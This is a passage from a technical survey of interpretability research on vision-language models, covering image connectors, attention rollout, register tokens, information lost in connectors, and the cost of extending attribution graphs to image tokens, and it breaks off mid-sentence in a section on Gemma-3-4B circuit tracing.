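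*Grid2Matrix* (2026) describes an experiment that could distinguish between the first two explanations. The experiment trains a small network on the encoder's output, before the connector, to recover the layout of a grid in a picture, and compares the network's answer with the model's written answer. If the small network succeeds where the model fails, the encoder's output contained the information and a later stage lost it or didn't use it.

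### Four connectors

Connectors differ in how many vectors they combine into one image token, and so in how closely a token corresponds to a place in the picture. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied three of the four connectors below. The figures for Gemma 3 are from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*.

| Model | What the connector does | Vectors in | Image tokens out | Area behind one token |
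|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Applies the same two-layer MLP to each vector | 576 | 576 | 1 patch |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Merges neighbouring vectors with an MLP | 576 | 144 | 4 patches |
| Gemma 3 | Averages neighbouring vectors, then multiplies by a matrix | 4,096 | 256 | 16 patches |
| Idefics2 | Mixes all the vectors using learned queries | 576 | 64 | The whole image |

LLaVA's connector keeps the one-to-one match between patches and tokens. It changes each vector, but never combines two of them.

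Gemma 3 combines blocks of 4 by 4 patches. If $h_p$ is the encoder's vector for patch $p$, and $W$ is the connector's matrix, the image token for a block is

$$v = W\Big(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{p} h_p\Big) = \sum_{p} \frac{1}{16}\,W h_p.$$

The second form is useful for tracing because it splits the token into 16 contributions, one per patch. An edge from this token to a feature could therefore be divided exactly among the patches, with any normalisation held fixed as in the rest of the graph. The language model, however, receives only the sum. Suppose one entry of the vectors responds to whiskers. A value of 8 at one patch and zero at the other 15 gives an average of 0.5, and so does 0.5 at all 16. Unless the encoder has encoded the position in some other entry, the language model can't distinguish a whisker in one corner from a faint texture across the block.

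Idefics2 instead uses a perceiver resampler as its connector, with 64 trained query vectors. Over several rounds, each query attends to all 576 patch vectors and collects a weighted mixture of them. The resulting tokens are ordered in the sequence, but they don't correspond to positions in the image. The closest thing to a location for each token is its query's attention weights, which differ from image to image. The connector has 743 million parameters, compared with 21 million for LLaVA's.

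### Finding a token's place in the photograph

When a connector preserves a grid, the simplest way to locate a token in the image is to calculate its position from its number in the sequence. Damianos and colleagues convert this number into pixel coordinates using the grid information from the image processor. Gemma 3 has 16 tokens per row. Since 100 = 6 × 16 + 4, token 100 is in row 6 and column 4, counting from zero. Its square starts 336 pixels from the top of the resized image and 224 pixels from the left.

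This gives the token's nominal position, but the encoder's mixing means that its content may have come from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the sources of each token with attention rollout, which follows attention weights back through the encoder:

1. Run the photograph through SigLIP and record the attention weights in the last few layers.
2. In each of those layers, select the heads with the lowest entropy, meaning those that concentrate on few positions, and average their attention matrices.
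3. Add the identity matrix, because each vector also keeps its own content in the residual stream, and rescale every row to sum to 1.
4. Multiply the matrices of all these layers together.
5. Extract the part that concerns the image, and turn each token's row into a heat map over the photograph.

In an example with two patches, one on fur and one on water, the fur patch gives 80% of its first-layer attention to itself and 20% to the water patch. Adding the identity makes these weights 1.8 and 0.2, and rescaling makes them 0.9 and 0.1. The same step gives the water patch weights of 0.4 on fur and 0.6 on water. In the second layer, the fur patch attends only to the water patch, so adding the identity and rescaling gives it weights of 0.5 on itself and 0.5 on the water patch. Its final share of fur is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, so after two layers rollout attributes 35% of the fur patch to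 the water.

This calculation puts the later layer's matrix on the left of the product, which is necessary for each row to list a patch's sources. The paper's formula puts the earliest layer on the left. If the water patch's row in the second layer is 0.1 and 0.9, the paper's order gives the fur patch a fur share of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, so the patch seems to contain more water than fur. The program may use the correct order, but someone who reimplements the method from the paper would get different maps.

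For the last step, the paper describes extracting a 256-by-256 matrix for the tokens that enter the language model, but those tokens don't exist until the connector has averaged the encoder's 4,096 vectors. A consistent version would average the 16 rows that belong to each token's block.

The maps take little compute. Yang and colleagues produced them for 28,000 images in about two hours on one H100, and used them to help experts label features active on image tokens. They left the maps unrefined so that the experts would see the raw information. They list the maps as a limitation of their work because the maps "sometimes fail to localize relevant regions".

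There are several possible reasons for that. Rollout uses only attention weights, so it ignores what a head does with the vectors it collects and everything the encoder's MLPs do. Adding the identity assumes that half of each vector stays in place at every layer, whatever the real proportion is. The mixing that happens in the earlier layers is left out. SigLIP may also be a particularly difficult case. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) reports that in LLaVA-OneVision, another model with a SigLIP encoder, attention is much flatter than in CLIP, with the top weight only about twice the median. Heat maps from such weights would be close to uniform, which is presumably why selecting the most focused heads helps.

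The grid mapping avoids these estimates, but it assumes that content stays in its original position. The patch ablations by Damianos and colleagues are good evidence that their method found tokens that mattered. To show that the pixels under those tokens mattered, a researcher would have to blank out the pixels before the encoder runs.

### Background patches and register tokens

Most image patches mix with others to varying degrees, but some seem to lose most of their own content. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found such patches in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. About 2% of its output vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These long vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

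To find out what these vectors contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes, simple models that try to read one piece of information from a single vector:

| What the probe had to recover | Ordinary patches | Patches with very long vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the grid (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| The image's class in ImageNet (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
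| The type of car in a picture (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

A patch of empty road could thus reveal more about the type of car than an ordinary patch, but less about the road. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoder identifies patches with little useful content and reuses them to store information about the whole image. They then trained encoders with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The encoder can store information in these tokens, which are discarded at the end. With registers, the image patches no longer had very long vectors.

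Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the experiments on more encoders. OpenCLIP is the most relevant here because it was trained on pairs of images and captions, like the encoders of many multimodal models. In its base-sized version, a single long vector gave the right image class 69.5% of the time, compared with 59.2% for an ordinary one, and the long vectors were again worse for recovering pixels. The results for position were mixed. The smallest DINOv2 model had no patches with long vectors, and in encoders with a hierarchical design the long vectors held other kinds of information, so the finding has to be checked for each encoder.

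In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) went further than probing by changing the encoder's computation. They traced the long vectors in OpenCLIP to a small set of neurons, fewer than ten of which stood out in the layer where the vectors appear. Moving these neurons' activity to another patch made the long vector appear there instead. When they moved it onto the misleading words in typographic attacks on CLIP, the attacks' success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the text's pixels worked equally well (7.6%). A patch that takes on this role therefore loses its own content, at least for CLIP's classification.

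Researchers disagree about what the long vectors do in a language model. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, found three to five per image in LLaVA-7B, and each received about seven times as much attention as an ordinary image token. They passed the image tokens through the language model in isolation and recorded the words it predicted. On 300 photographs of cats, the long vectors were strongly associated with "cat", and the other tokens much less so. The model still did well on questions about the overall content of simple images when these tokens were its only visual input.

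Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*. The average long vector was almost the same across 1,000 images, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Deleting these vectors barely changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's average benchmark score, from 52.7 to 52.8. The language model also largely ignored the long vectors, which contradicts the attention measurements by Luo and colleagues.

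The other two findings are easier to reconcile. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the vectors' largest entries, and Luo and colleagues found that the long vectors always produce high values in the same few dimensions of the language model. Two vectors could nearly match in those dimensions and still differ in smaller entries that identify a cat. Like a harmless knockout, a harmless deletion shows only that the model can work without the token. Similarly, when Jiang and colleagues moved the long vectors' content into an extra token in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B and withheld that token from the language model, the average score stayed at 46.2.

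*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) proposes a third interpretation, that the long vectors store background texture. Its evidence is weaker because the feature labels came from captions of the patches where each feature was most active. Those patches are mostly background, so the captions would mention background regardless of what the vectors contained.

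Gemma 3 averages each block of 16 patch vectors into one image token, so an unusually long vector could dominate the token. A vector ten times as long as each of the other 15 would supply 40% of the block's total length. If 2% of the 4,096 patches were like this, there would be about 80 of them, enough to affect almost a third of the 256 tokens. The tenfold length and the 2% were measured in DINOv2, so they are a reason to check Gemma 3's encoder but don't show that it has the problem. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found the problem to be substantially more severe in SigLIP2, the successor to Gemma 3's encoder. If a graph of the otter photograph gave great weight to a token over open water, the model might be using the water itself or a summary of the whole picture stored in that token.

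### How much the connector loses

Li and colleagues measured what connectors do to visual information in two ways. In the first, they found the $k$ images most similar to each image (its nearest neighbours), using the encoder's vectors and then the connector's output, and calculated the share that appeared in both lists. If two of three neighbours appear in both, the overlap is 67%. The overlap was at most 61.6% for LLaVA, at $k = 100$, around 50% for Idefics2 and only about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL.

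A low overlap means that the connector rearranged the images, which may be an improvement. Li and colleagues also searched a collection of bird photographs covering 200 species and measured recall among the first five results. Recall fell from 21.8% to 17.2% after LLaVA's connector and from 30.8% to 25.3% after Idefics2's. (Their text gives the relative fall for LLaVA as 41.4%, but these figures give 21%.) For Qwen2.5-VL, the connector with the lowest overlap, recall rose from 11.7% to 26.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that it rose because Qwen's developers kept training the encoder together with the rest of the model.

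The second measurement is closer to what is needed for a causal graph because it is made on single patches. Li and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output, and treated the error at each patch as a sign of lost information. On photographs from the standard COCO collection, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL.

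These errors depend on the reconstruction network as well as the connector, so they don't show that Qwen's connector loses twelve times as much as LLaVA's. The reconstruction network for LLaVA was a simple MLP, and those for the other two were transformers. When Li and colleagues tried a transformer on LLaVA, with the same connector and images, its error was over four times that of the MLP. They had also standardised the vectors, so if the errors are averages per entry, as their size suggests, always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1. The network for Qwen2.5-VL may simply have failed to learn. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate losses in the connector from the limits of the reconstruction network.

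Comparisons within one model are safer. Li and colleagues used questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photographs, with the region containing the answer marked in each image. For LLaVA, larger errors inside that region were associated with wrong answers, while errors elsewhere were not. For example, LLaVA answered "18" when asked "What is the fifth number?" The fifth number was 8, and patches covering it were among the ten with the largest errors. For Idefics2, errors anywhere in the image were associated with wrong answers, as one might expect when every token draws on the whole image. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship.

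These are correlations, and a blurred digit could be hard both to reconstruct and to read. In captioning, the rank correlation between error and caption quality was only −0.08 to −0.10 for LLaVA and −0.21 to −0.23 for Idefics2.

Coarse information survives. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in 13 models, a linear probe on the average of all the image tokens identified which of 20 categories a picture belonged to 74.4% to 78.5% of the time. Finer details can survive too. Fan and colleagues fitted an object or a piece of text into a single patch and found that one image token often encoded the object's identity, colour and shape together. Neither result shows whether a detail's position survived. Li and colleagues provide no measurements for Gemma 3, but the averaging must discard whatever distinguishes the 16 vectors in a block from their mean.

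### Extending the graph to the pixels

The encoder is itself a transformer with a residual stream, so the same method should in principle work on it. The researcher would need:

- a transcoder for every MLP in the encoder, trained on images;
- fixed attention patterns and normalisation throughout the encoder, with an error node for each layer and patch;
- a way through the connector, which is exact for Gemma 3's averaging, but needs another transcoder for an MLP connector and fixed attention weights for learned queries.

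*Beyond Semantics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders on CLIP's encoder to look for features that carry information about the whole image. Those features could help label nodes, but they would not give the simple edges of a transcoder graph. The neurons found by Jiang and colleagues would presumably appear in such a graph as nodes that control where information is stored and have no visual meaning to label.

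Extending the graph back through the encoder would mainly help by tracing paths to known places in the photograph. At the encoder's input, before any attention, a patch's vector depends only on its own 14 by 14 pixels and its position. But in Gemma 3 the graph would need 16 times as many positions for the image, and every patch can affect every other. The paths would be longer, with more places to end in an error node. With attention held fixed, the graph would still not show why the encoder attended to one patch rather than another, which might be what went wrong with the sixth finger.

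A more modest approach would keep the existing graph and measure the encoder's mixing by experiment. A researcher could paint over one 56-by-56 square of the photograph, rerun the encoder and connector, and record how much each image token changed. Doing this for all 256 squares would take 256 encoder runs, with no transcoders or backward passes. The resulting table of how strongly each square affects each image token could replace both the grid mapping and the rollout maps. It would miss information that several squares share, because painting over one would leave the others intact.

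## How image tokens multiply the nodes and edges

One image of 256 tokens can bring about 418,000 feature nodes and 85 billion candidate edges into an attribution graph. Both figures are arithmetic, not measurements. They apply the growth laws for text graphs to the settings that Yang and colleagues used for Gemma-3-4B, with 34 layers, 256 image tokens and 48 active features at each layer and position. The feature nodes number 34 × 256 × 48 = 417,792. For the edges, there are 561 ordered pairs of layers, 256² ordered pairs of positions and 48² pairs of features:

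$$561 \times 65{,}536 \times 2{,}304 \approx 84.7 \text{ billion}.$$

The table compares this with a text prompt of ten tokens in the same model. The last row assumes a square matrix of feature-to-feature weights, with four bytes per entry.

| | Ten text tokens | One image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature nodes | 16,320 | 417,792 | 25.6 |
| Error nodes | 340 | 8,704 | 25.6 |
| Candidate edges between features | 71 million | 85 billion | 1,192 |
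| Size of the matrix | 1.1 GB | 698 GB | 655 |

Yang and colleagues computed their graphs with two bytes per number, which would halve the matrix to about 350 GB. That is still more than four times the memory of an 80 GB H100.

These counts are upper limits, and they probably overstate how much there is to explain. Because the limit is 48 at every position, a token over open water can supply as many nodes as one over the otter's face. Yang and colleagues note that most images are too simple for all 256 tokens to activate distinct features. Their graphs often contained many near-duplicate visual features.

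If ten text tokens follow the photograph, the total rises to 88 billion candidate edges. About 96% of them run between image positions or within one, 3.3 billion run from the image to the text, and 71 million stay within the text. Every path from an image feature to the answer must use one of the 3.3 billion image-to-text edges or a direct edge to the output.

### The effect of two-way attention

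The edge count grew by more than the square of 25.6 because Gemma 3's image tokens attend to each other in both directions. With one-way attention, the first image token could receive information only from its own position, the second from two positions, and so on up to 256. That would give 256 × 257 / 2 = 32,896 pairs of positions instead of 65,536, and 42.5 billion candidate edges instead of 84.7 billion.

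The ratio is 1.99 rather than 2 because a position's link to itself counts once in both cases. Two-way attention doesn't change the number of features, backward passes or matrix entries. With one-way attention, almost half of the matrix would be zero because later positions can't affect earlier ones.

The extra edges matter most for the top of the image, because image tokens run from the top left to the bottom right. With one-way attention, no other position could contribute to a feature at the first token, but with two-way attention the whole image could. Yang and colleagues had to adapt their graphs to include these edges.

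Other models allow even more links. In *PaliGemma* (2024), an earlier Google model, the image tokens can also attend to the prompt that follows them. A graph could then contain edges from the prompt to the image, and an image feature might partly reflect what the user asked. *Molmo2* (2026) describes a model in which image tokens can attend forward to one another, even across video frames. For a long video, nearly all the doubling comes from these links between frames, because only a small share of the token pairs are within a single frame.

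### What a cap of 7,500 features can cover

Circuit-tracer's cap of 7,500 feature nodes keeps the matrix to a manageable size, as Hanna and colleagues point out, but it is only 1.8% of the features one image can supply. A single layer exceeds the cap, because 256 positions with 48 features each make 12,288. Divided evenly among the image tokens, the cap would allow 29 features per token over all 34 layers, or less than one per layer. In practice, the image gets fewer, because text features count toward the same cap.

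The search also computes only a small share of the edges. A feature in the last layer has the most possible sources, 33 × 256 × 48 = 405,504 image features. Even if the search used its whole budget on last-layer image features, it would compute only 3.6% of the candidate edges between image features. But the search chooses features by their estimated influence, so the 1.8% of features it explores may account for much more than 1.8% of the influence on the output.

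The image also adds 34 × 256 = 8,704 error nodes, which is more than the cap. They need no backward passes, so they don't use up the budget. But before pruning, a capped graph can contain more error nodes than features whose inputs the search has explored.

### Image-token counts in current models

Gemma 3 uses 256 tokens per image, which is few by current standards. Its optional Pan & Scan method cuts large or elongated images into crops, and each crop adds another 256 tokens.

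Gemma 4 lets the user choose a limit of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image. Google DeepMind's resizing algorithm scales the image to fill that limit, then rounds the height and width down to multiples of 48 pixels. Each 48-by-48 square becomes one token. A square image therefore gets 16 × 16 = 256 tokens under the limit of 280 and 33 × 33 = 1,089 under the limit of 1,120.

*A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) gives the same counts for Gemma 4 but describes them as independent of the image's dimensions. The algorithm gives those exact counts for square images and slightly different counts for other shapes. For example, a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image would get 264 tokens when the limit is 280.

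In many other models, the number of image tokens grows with resolution. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that merges each block of 2 by 2 encoder vectors into one token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, and *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* gives the same coverage for Qwen 3.5. An image of 896 by 896 pixels therefore becomes 784 tokens. *VTCBench* (2025) gives 1,024 tokens for an image of that size in Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, which use smaller patches.

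A third group of models cuts the image into tiles and encodes each one separately. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compresses the 1,024 encoder vectors of each tile into 256 tokens, and its Flash version can compress a tile further, to 64. The previous version, InternVL3, also added a thumbnail of the whole image (*ERASE*, 2026). If InternVL3.5 does the same, four tiles plus the thumbnail produce 5 × 256 = 1,280 tokens. Each additional tile adds 256 tokens, whereas the count in Qwen models changes in small steps with the size of the image (*Not All Error Yields to Scale*, 2026).

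*Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026) describes the older LLaVA-NeXT as using up to four tiles and an overview, each with 576 tokens, for a total of up to 2,880.

Video multiplies the token count further. *TRACER* (2026), a study of hospital video, counted 8,640 tokens for Qwen3-VL 8B in a one-minute clip of 512 by 288 pixels at two frames a second. InternVL3.5-2B uses 256 tokens per frame, so its window of 40,960 tokens holds at most 158 frames, and *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports testing it with 144.

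The next table treats every model as if it had 34 layers, 48 active features per layer and position, and two-way attention among all its image tokens. The real models differ in depth, and one-way attention would roughly halve the edge counts.

| Model and input | Image tokens | Feature nodes | Candidate edges | Most that 7,500 features cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, square image, limit of 70 | 64 | 104,448 | 5.3 billion | 7.2% |
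| Gemma 3, one image | 256 | 417,792 | 85 billion | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 896 × 896 pixels | 784 | 1.3 million | 794 billion | 0.59% |
| Kimi-VL, 896 × 896 pixels | 1,024 | 1.7 million | 1.4 trillion | 0.45% |
| Gemma 3, four crops | 1,024 | 1.7 million | 1.4 trillion | 0.45% |
| Gemma 4, square image, limit of 1,120 | 1,089 | 1.8 million | 1.5 trillion | 0.42% |
| InternVL3.5, four tiles and a thumbnail | 1,280 | 2.1 million | 2.1 trillion | 0.36% |
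| Qwen3-VL, 1,920 × 1,080 pixels | 2,040 | 3.3 million | 5.4 trillion | 0.23% |
| Qwen3-VL, one minute of video | 8,640 | 14 million | 96 trillion | 0.05% |
| InternVL3.5-2B, 144 video frames | 36,864 | 60 million | 1,760 trillion | 0.01% |

A single still image can exceed the minute of video. *ERASE* puts a 4K image at around 16,000 tokens.

Token counts alone can understate the number of nodes in a graph. Qwen3-VL takes visual information from three intermediate levels of its encoder and adds it directly to the residual stream in the first three layers of the language model. This doesn't lengthen the sequence, but a graph would need up to three extra input nodes for every image token. For an image of 896 by 896 pixels, that is up to 2,352 extra nodes, all without incoming edges.

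Most layers in Gemma 3 are local, so their attention reaches only 1,024 tokens. A single image fits inside that window, but several crops and their text may not. The window reduces the edge count only slightly, because every sixth layer has no such limit and an edge can pass through any attention layer between its source and its target. Only 80 of the 561 pairs of layers have nothing but local attention between them.

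MOSS-VL avoids the quadratic growth. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) explains that its visual tokens stay outside the text sequence, and the language model accesses them through cross-attention in 12 of its 48 layers. The image therefore adds no feature nodes apart from those at a placeholder token. Under the same 34-layer assumption, a ten-token prompt would still have 16,320 features, and an image of 1,024 tokens would add at most 16.7 million edges from visual inputs to those features. With this design, however, nearly all of the visual processing happens in the encoder, which current graphs leave out.

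### What grows linearly and what grows quadratically

Doubling the number of image tokens doubles the feature nodes, the error nodes and the backward passes needed for a complete graph. It also quadruples the candidate edges and the size of the full matrix. Doubling the number of active features has the same effects, except that the number of error nodes doesn't change. In models like Qwen3-VL, doubling both the width and the height of an image quadruples the image tokens, which multiplies the candidate edges by 16.

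With a cap of 7,500 explored features, the number of backward passes stays at 7,500 plus the number of output nodes, however large the image is, and the stored edges grow only linearly with the number of image tokens. For the 256-token image, 7,500 rows with 417,792 columns would take up 12.5 GB at four bytes per entry, which fits on one GPU. But the share of features explored shrinks as tokens are added, so quadrupling the number of tokens cuts that share to a quarter.

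### Fewer active features

Keeping 24 features per layer and position instead of 48 would halve the feature nodes to 208,896 and cut the edges to 21 billion. The number of error nodes would stay at 8,704, but each would probably carry more of the MLP's output, so more paths would end at error nodes. Yang and colleagues varied the size of the transcoder's dictionary, but not the number of features that can be active at once.

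Applying the same feature limit at every position seems particularly wasteful for photographs, since plain background presumably needs fewer features than a face. Yang and colleagues suggest two training methods that let the number vary, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, for future work, along with cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues measured 88 active features per token with a cross-layer transcoder in a text model. At that rate, an image of 256 tokens would add 22,528 features, and a cap of 7,500 would cover about a third of them. Images may well need more features per token than text does, in which case the cap would cover a smaller share.

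### More pooling

Pooling 256 image tokens to 64 would save more, leaving a quarter of the features and a sixteenth of the edges. In Gemma 3, each token would nominally cover 112 by 112 pixels instead of 56 by 56, so even a perfect graph would locate evidence less precisely. The model would also need retraining, so the graph would explain the retrained model rather than the original.

Some developers have already done that training. Wang and colleagues report that InternVL3.5-Flash, which assigns either 64 or 256 tokens to each tile, uses half as many visual tokens with almost no loss in performance. Halving the tokens halves the number of features and reduces the number of edges to a quarter.

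Pooling also lets a model use more pixels without adding nodes. Google DeepMind trained a 2-billion-parameter test model with encoders of different resolutions, always giving the language model 256 tokens. Raising the resolution from 256 to 896 pixels a side improved its score from 31.9 to 59.8 on DocVQA, a test of questions about documents. Extra tokens can still help with small print. Pan & Scan raised the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3's score on questions about infographics from 44.1 to 57.0, but four crops would have 16 times as many edges as one image.

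### Lower resolution

Shrinking a picture before tracing is the easiest way to reduce the number of nodes and edges, but it doesn't work for every model. In Qwen3-VL, going from 896 to 448 pixels a side reduces the tokens from 784 to 196 and the edges from 794 billion to 50 billion. In Gemma 3 it makes no difference, because the software enlarges the picture back to 896 pixels. In Gemma 4, the user has to lower the token limit instead.

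Lowering the limit on image tokens hurts some tasks more than others. When Google DeepMind lowered Gemma 4's limit from 1,120 to 280, the 31-billion-parameter model's score on MMMU Pro, a test of academic questions with images, hardly changed (76.9 to 75.8). On infographics, its score fell from 92.0 to 82.8, and the encoder-free 12-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.4 to 58.7. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which uses the Gemma 4 vision encoder for search, found a similar pattern. Average quality on images began to level off at a limit of 280, while results on tasks that depended on fine detail kept improving well beyond it.

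Lowering the image-token limit may change how the model reaches an answer, even if the answer stays the same. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) lowered the limit from 1,120 to 280 in three Gemma 4 models and measured attention in the local layers on 100 images. The question's attention to the strongest image token fell by a factor of three to five, and more attention went to the text before the image. A graph traced at the lower limit might therefore misrepresent how the model handles the same picture at full resolution.

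## February to May 2026: the first attribution graphs of vision-language models

Two research groups traced how Gemma-3-4B processes images, even though a single photograph can add about 418,000 features to an attribution graph. Yang and colleagues published their work on 23 February 2026 and describe it as the first circuit tracing for vision-language models. They read a handful of graphs closely and named the features in them. Damianos and colleagues followed in May with a study meant to extend this work. They mostly left the features unnamed and looked for measurable differences between graphs.

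### Training the transcoders

Both groups trained a separate transcoder for each of the model's 34 MLPs, using text and images together.

| | Yang and colleagues | Damianos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features per layer | 163,840 | 40,960 |
| Most features active at one position | 48 | 64 |
| Training data | 144,000 passages of 2,048 text tokens; 216,000 images with captions or questions | 200 million text tokens, then 300 million tokens of images with text |
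| Time | About 60 hours on eight H100s | About 7 hours per layer on one A100 |
| Total GPU hours | 480 | 238 |

The first figure is based on the assumption that the formula in Yang and colleagues' paper, which includes a factor of 34, gives the number of features in all layers combined. That total would be 5.6 million. Their training data contained about 295 million text tokens and 55 million image tokens, so only about one token in six came from an image.

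To find out whether the images helped, Yang and colleagues also trained transcoders on text alone. The transcoders trained on images and text had a lower reconstruction error in every layer, and the gap was widest in the middle layers. They conclude that visual features make the model's representations easier to explain. However, they tested each set of transcoders on the kind of data it was trained on. The error may be lower only because image tokens are easier to reconstruct than text, since many neighbouring image tokens are nearly alike.

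Damianos and colleagues tried several limits on the number of active features. The unexplained variance was 5.1% with 32 features, 4.9% with 64 or 128, and 5.4% with 256. More features should allow a better reconstruction, so the worse result at 256 suggests that training had not finished or had gone less well. Raising the limit above 64 did not improve the reconstruction, and each additional active feature would have added a possible node to the graph.

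Yang and colleagues found many more dead features, which had failed to activate for long stretches of training, in the early layers than in later ones. They suggest that the early layers may hold densely packed vectors from the vision encoder, or may need a much larger dictionary. In the main text, they describe early features for fine visual detail, such as digits and textures. But in the supplement, they say they had no reliable way to identify features for patterns and colours in these layers, although they believe such features exist. The feature labels are therefore least dependable close to the image tokens, where a trace of visual evidence has to end.

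### Twenty minutes per graph

Yang and colleagues computed the graphs by extending the circuit-tracer library to Gemma 3's image input. They kept the library's default cap of 7,500 feature nodes. Each graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100.

Text graphs are much faster to compute. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the same library and the same cap on text prompts, and reports times from a few seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Gemma-3-4B is less than a third the size of the larger model, yet its graphs for prompts with images took at least ten times as long. The cap limits the number of backward passes, but an image adds at least 256 positions to each pass. Different hardware and the slower code for Gemma 3 may also account for some of the difference.

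The paper describes the pruning in two ways. According to the method section, Yang and colleagues removed every edge with an absolute weight below a fixed minimum, $\epsilon$, whose value is not given. The experiments section describes cumulative thresholds of 80% of the influence for nodes and 98% for edges. These rules can produce very different graphs, because a fixed minimum ignores whether an edge matters to the output. Yang and colleagues probably used the cumulative thresholds, since these are the library's defaults and the paper gives their values. The fixed minimum may be a simplification, or an extra step to remove edges close to zero. Anyone reproducing the graphs should check the published code rather than follow the method section.

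After pruning, a graph usually had fewer than 2,000 features, still far more than anyone can take in at once.

### Finding out what the features mean

A graph identifies a feature only by its layer, position and index. To interpret a feature, Yang and colleagues ran 28,000 images and 10,000 text passages through the model and recorded which of them activated it most. Human experts then looked for what those inputs had in common, using the attention-rollout heat maps when the feature was on image tokens.

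Tools for text models usually calculate these examples once for every feature. Yang and colleagues did it only for the features in the graph they were studying. For about 1,000 features, this took 20 hours on an H100, 60 times as long as it took to compute the graph.

Images are an inefficient source of examples. As Yang and colleagues explain, a paragraph of a few hundred text tokens can supply hundreds of useful examples, since a token and its context often show what a feature does. One image takes up 256 positions, but in a bad case all of them together may be no more informative than a single text token. Choosing pictures for the task helps. Yang and colleagues used between 20 and 100 per task, which added almost nothing to the computing time.

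Better software could reduce the 20 hours. The 38,000 examples contain about 28 million tokens. By a rough estimate, one H100 running at half its theoretical speed could pass them through the model and the transcoders in under an hour. Most of the time probably goes into recording, sorting and storing activations.

The last step was to draw the circuit by hand, adding up the edges between the merged nodes. Yang and colleagues preferred this to an automated method because they thought human-annotated circuits were the most accurate. They don't report how long it took.

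### From Mars to Earth

One circuit, from a photograph of Mars with the words "This is the planet", began with features for planets in general and continued through more specific ones to a single feature for both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. This last feature contributed most to the output.

The planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although neither was in the photograph. Yang and colleagues interpret this as an association between images that doesn't depend on words. Alternatively, the "space shuttle" feature may respond to pictures of space in general, and shuttles may just happen to be common among its strongest examples.

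They tested the circuit by swapping features between two photographs:

1. They traced the same prompt with a photograph of Mars and with one of Earth, and identified the visual features for each planet.
2. They ran the Mars prompt again and suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers.
3. In the same run, they set the Earth features to chosen values.
4. They let the model continue and checked its later features and its answer.

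To change a feature's activation from $z$ to $v$, the software adds $(v-z)\,d$ to the residual stream, where $d$ is the feature's decoder vector. Setting a feature with an activation of 6 to zero subtracts six times its decoder vector. After the swap, the later features and the output changed to concepts related to Earth.

The result is good evidence that the chosen features affect the answer. Like the swap of Texas features for California ones in Gemma-2-2B, it doesn't test the size of any edge. It also provides no evidence about the features that the cap and the pruning removed. Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the effect in the original model could be weaker.

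This is one worked example. Yang and colleagues checked the outputs of their interventions by eye and did not report a success rate over many photographs. They acknowledge that quantitative evaluation was difficult because of the amount of human work involved. Their findings about circuits come from individual cases, and the averages in their paper describe only the transcoders.

### Where pictures and words meet

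The most general finding is that features with both a visual and a verbal meaning appear only from about layer 20 of 34. In earlier layers, most features respond to either images or text. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' result that image vectors resemble the equivalent text vectors only late in the model.

The boundary at layer 20 is less sharp than it sounds. When Yang and colleagues discuss reconstruction errors, they place the integration of visual information in the middle layers, around layer 15, but elsewhere they write that the visual and verbal streams merge in the final layers. As an exception, the image tokens for a picture of an incomplete addition activated a feature for the numbers 0 to 5 in the lower layers. They take this as a sign that the streams may merge earlier for simple concepts. The paper does not count joint features at each layer over many images, which would show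 whether layer 20 is a real turning point.

In the addition example, a picture of 1 + 2 activated visual features for the numeral 3 in the intermediate layers, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the model did part of the sum visually. But a feature for "3" could help compute the answer or merely represent an answer computed elsewhere. Yang and colleagues list this ambiguity among the limits of their method. They also found verbal features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers, and these may have done the calculation instead.

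Yang and colleagues studied only Gemma-3-4B, and they suspect that its vision encoder and two-way image attention made tracing harder than in other models. The transcoders also produced near-duplicate visual features that filled up the graphs. Each duplicate takes a place under the cap and has to be labelled, even if it adds nothing to the explanation.

### Which parts of the picture mattered

Damianos and colleagues began with photographs and captions from the Flickr30K collection. For nouns and adjectives in a caption, they ranked the image tokens by how much each one supported the word. The score of a token is

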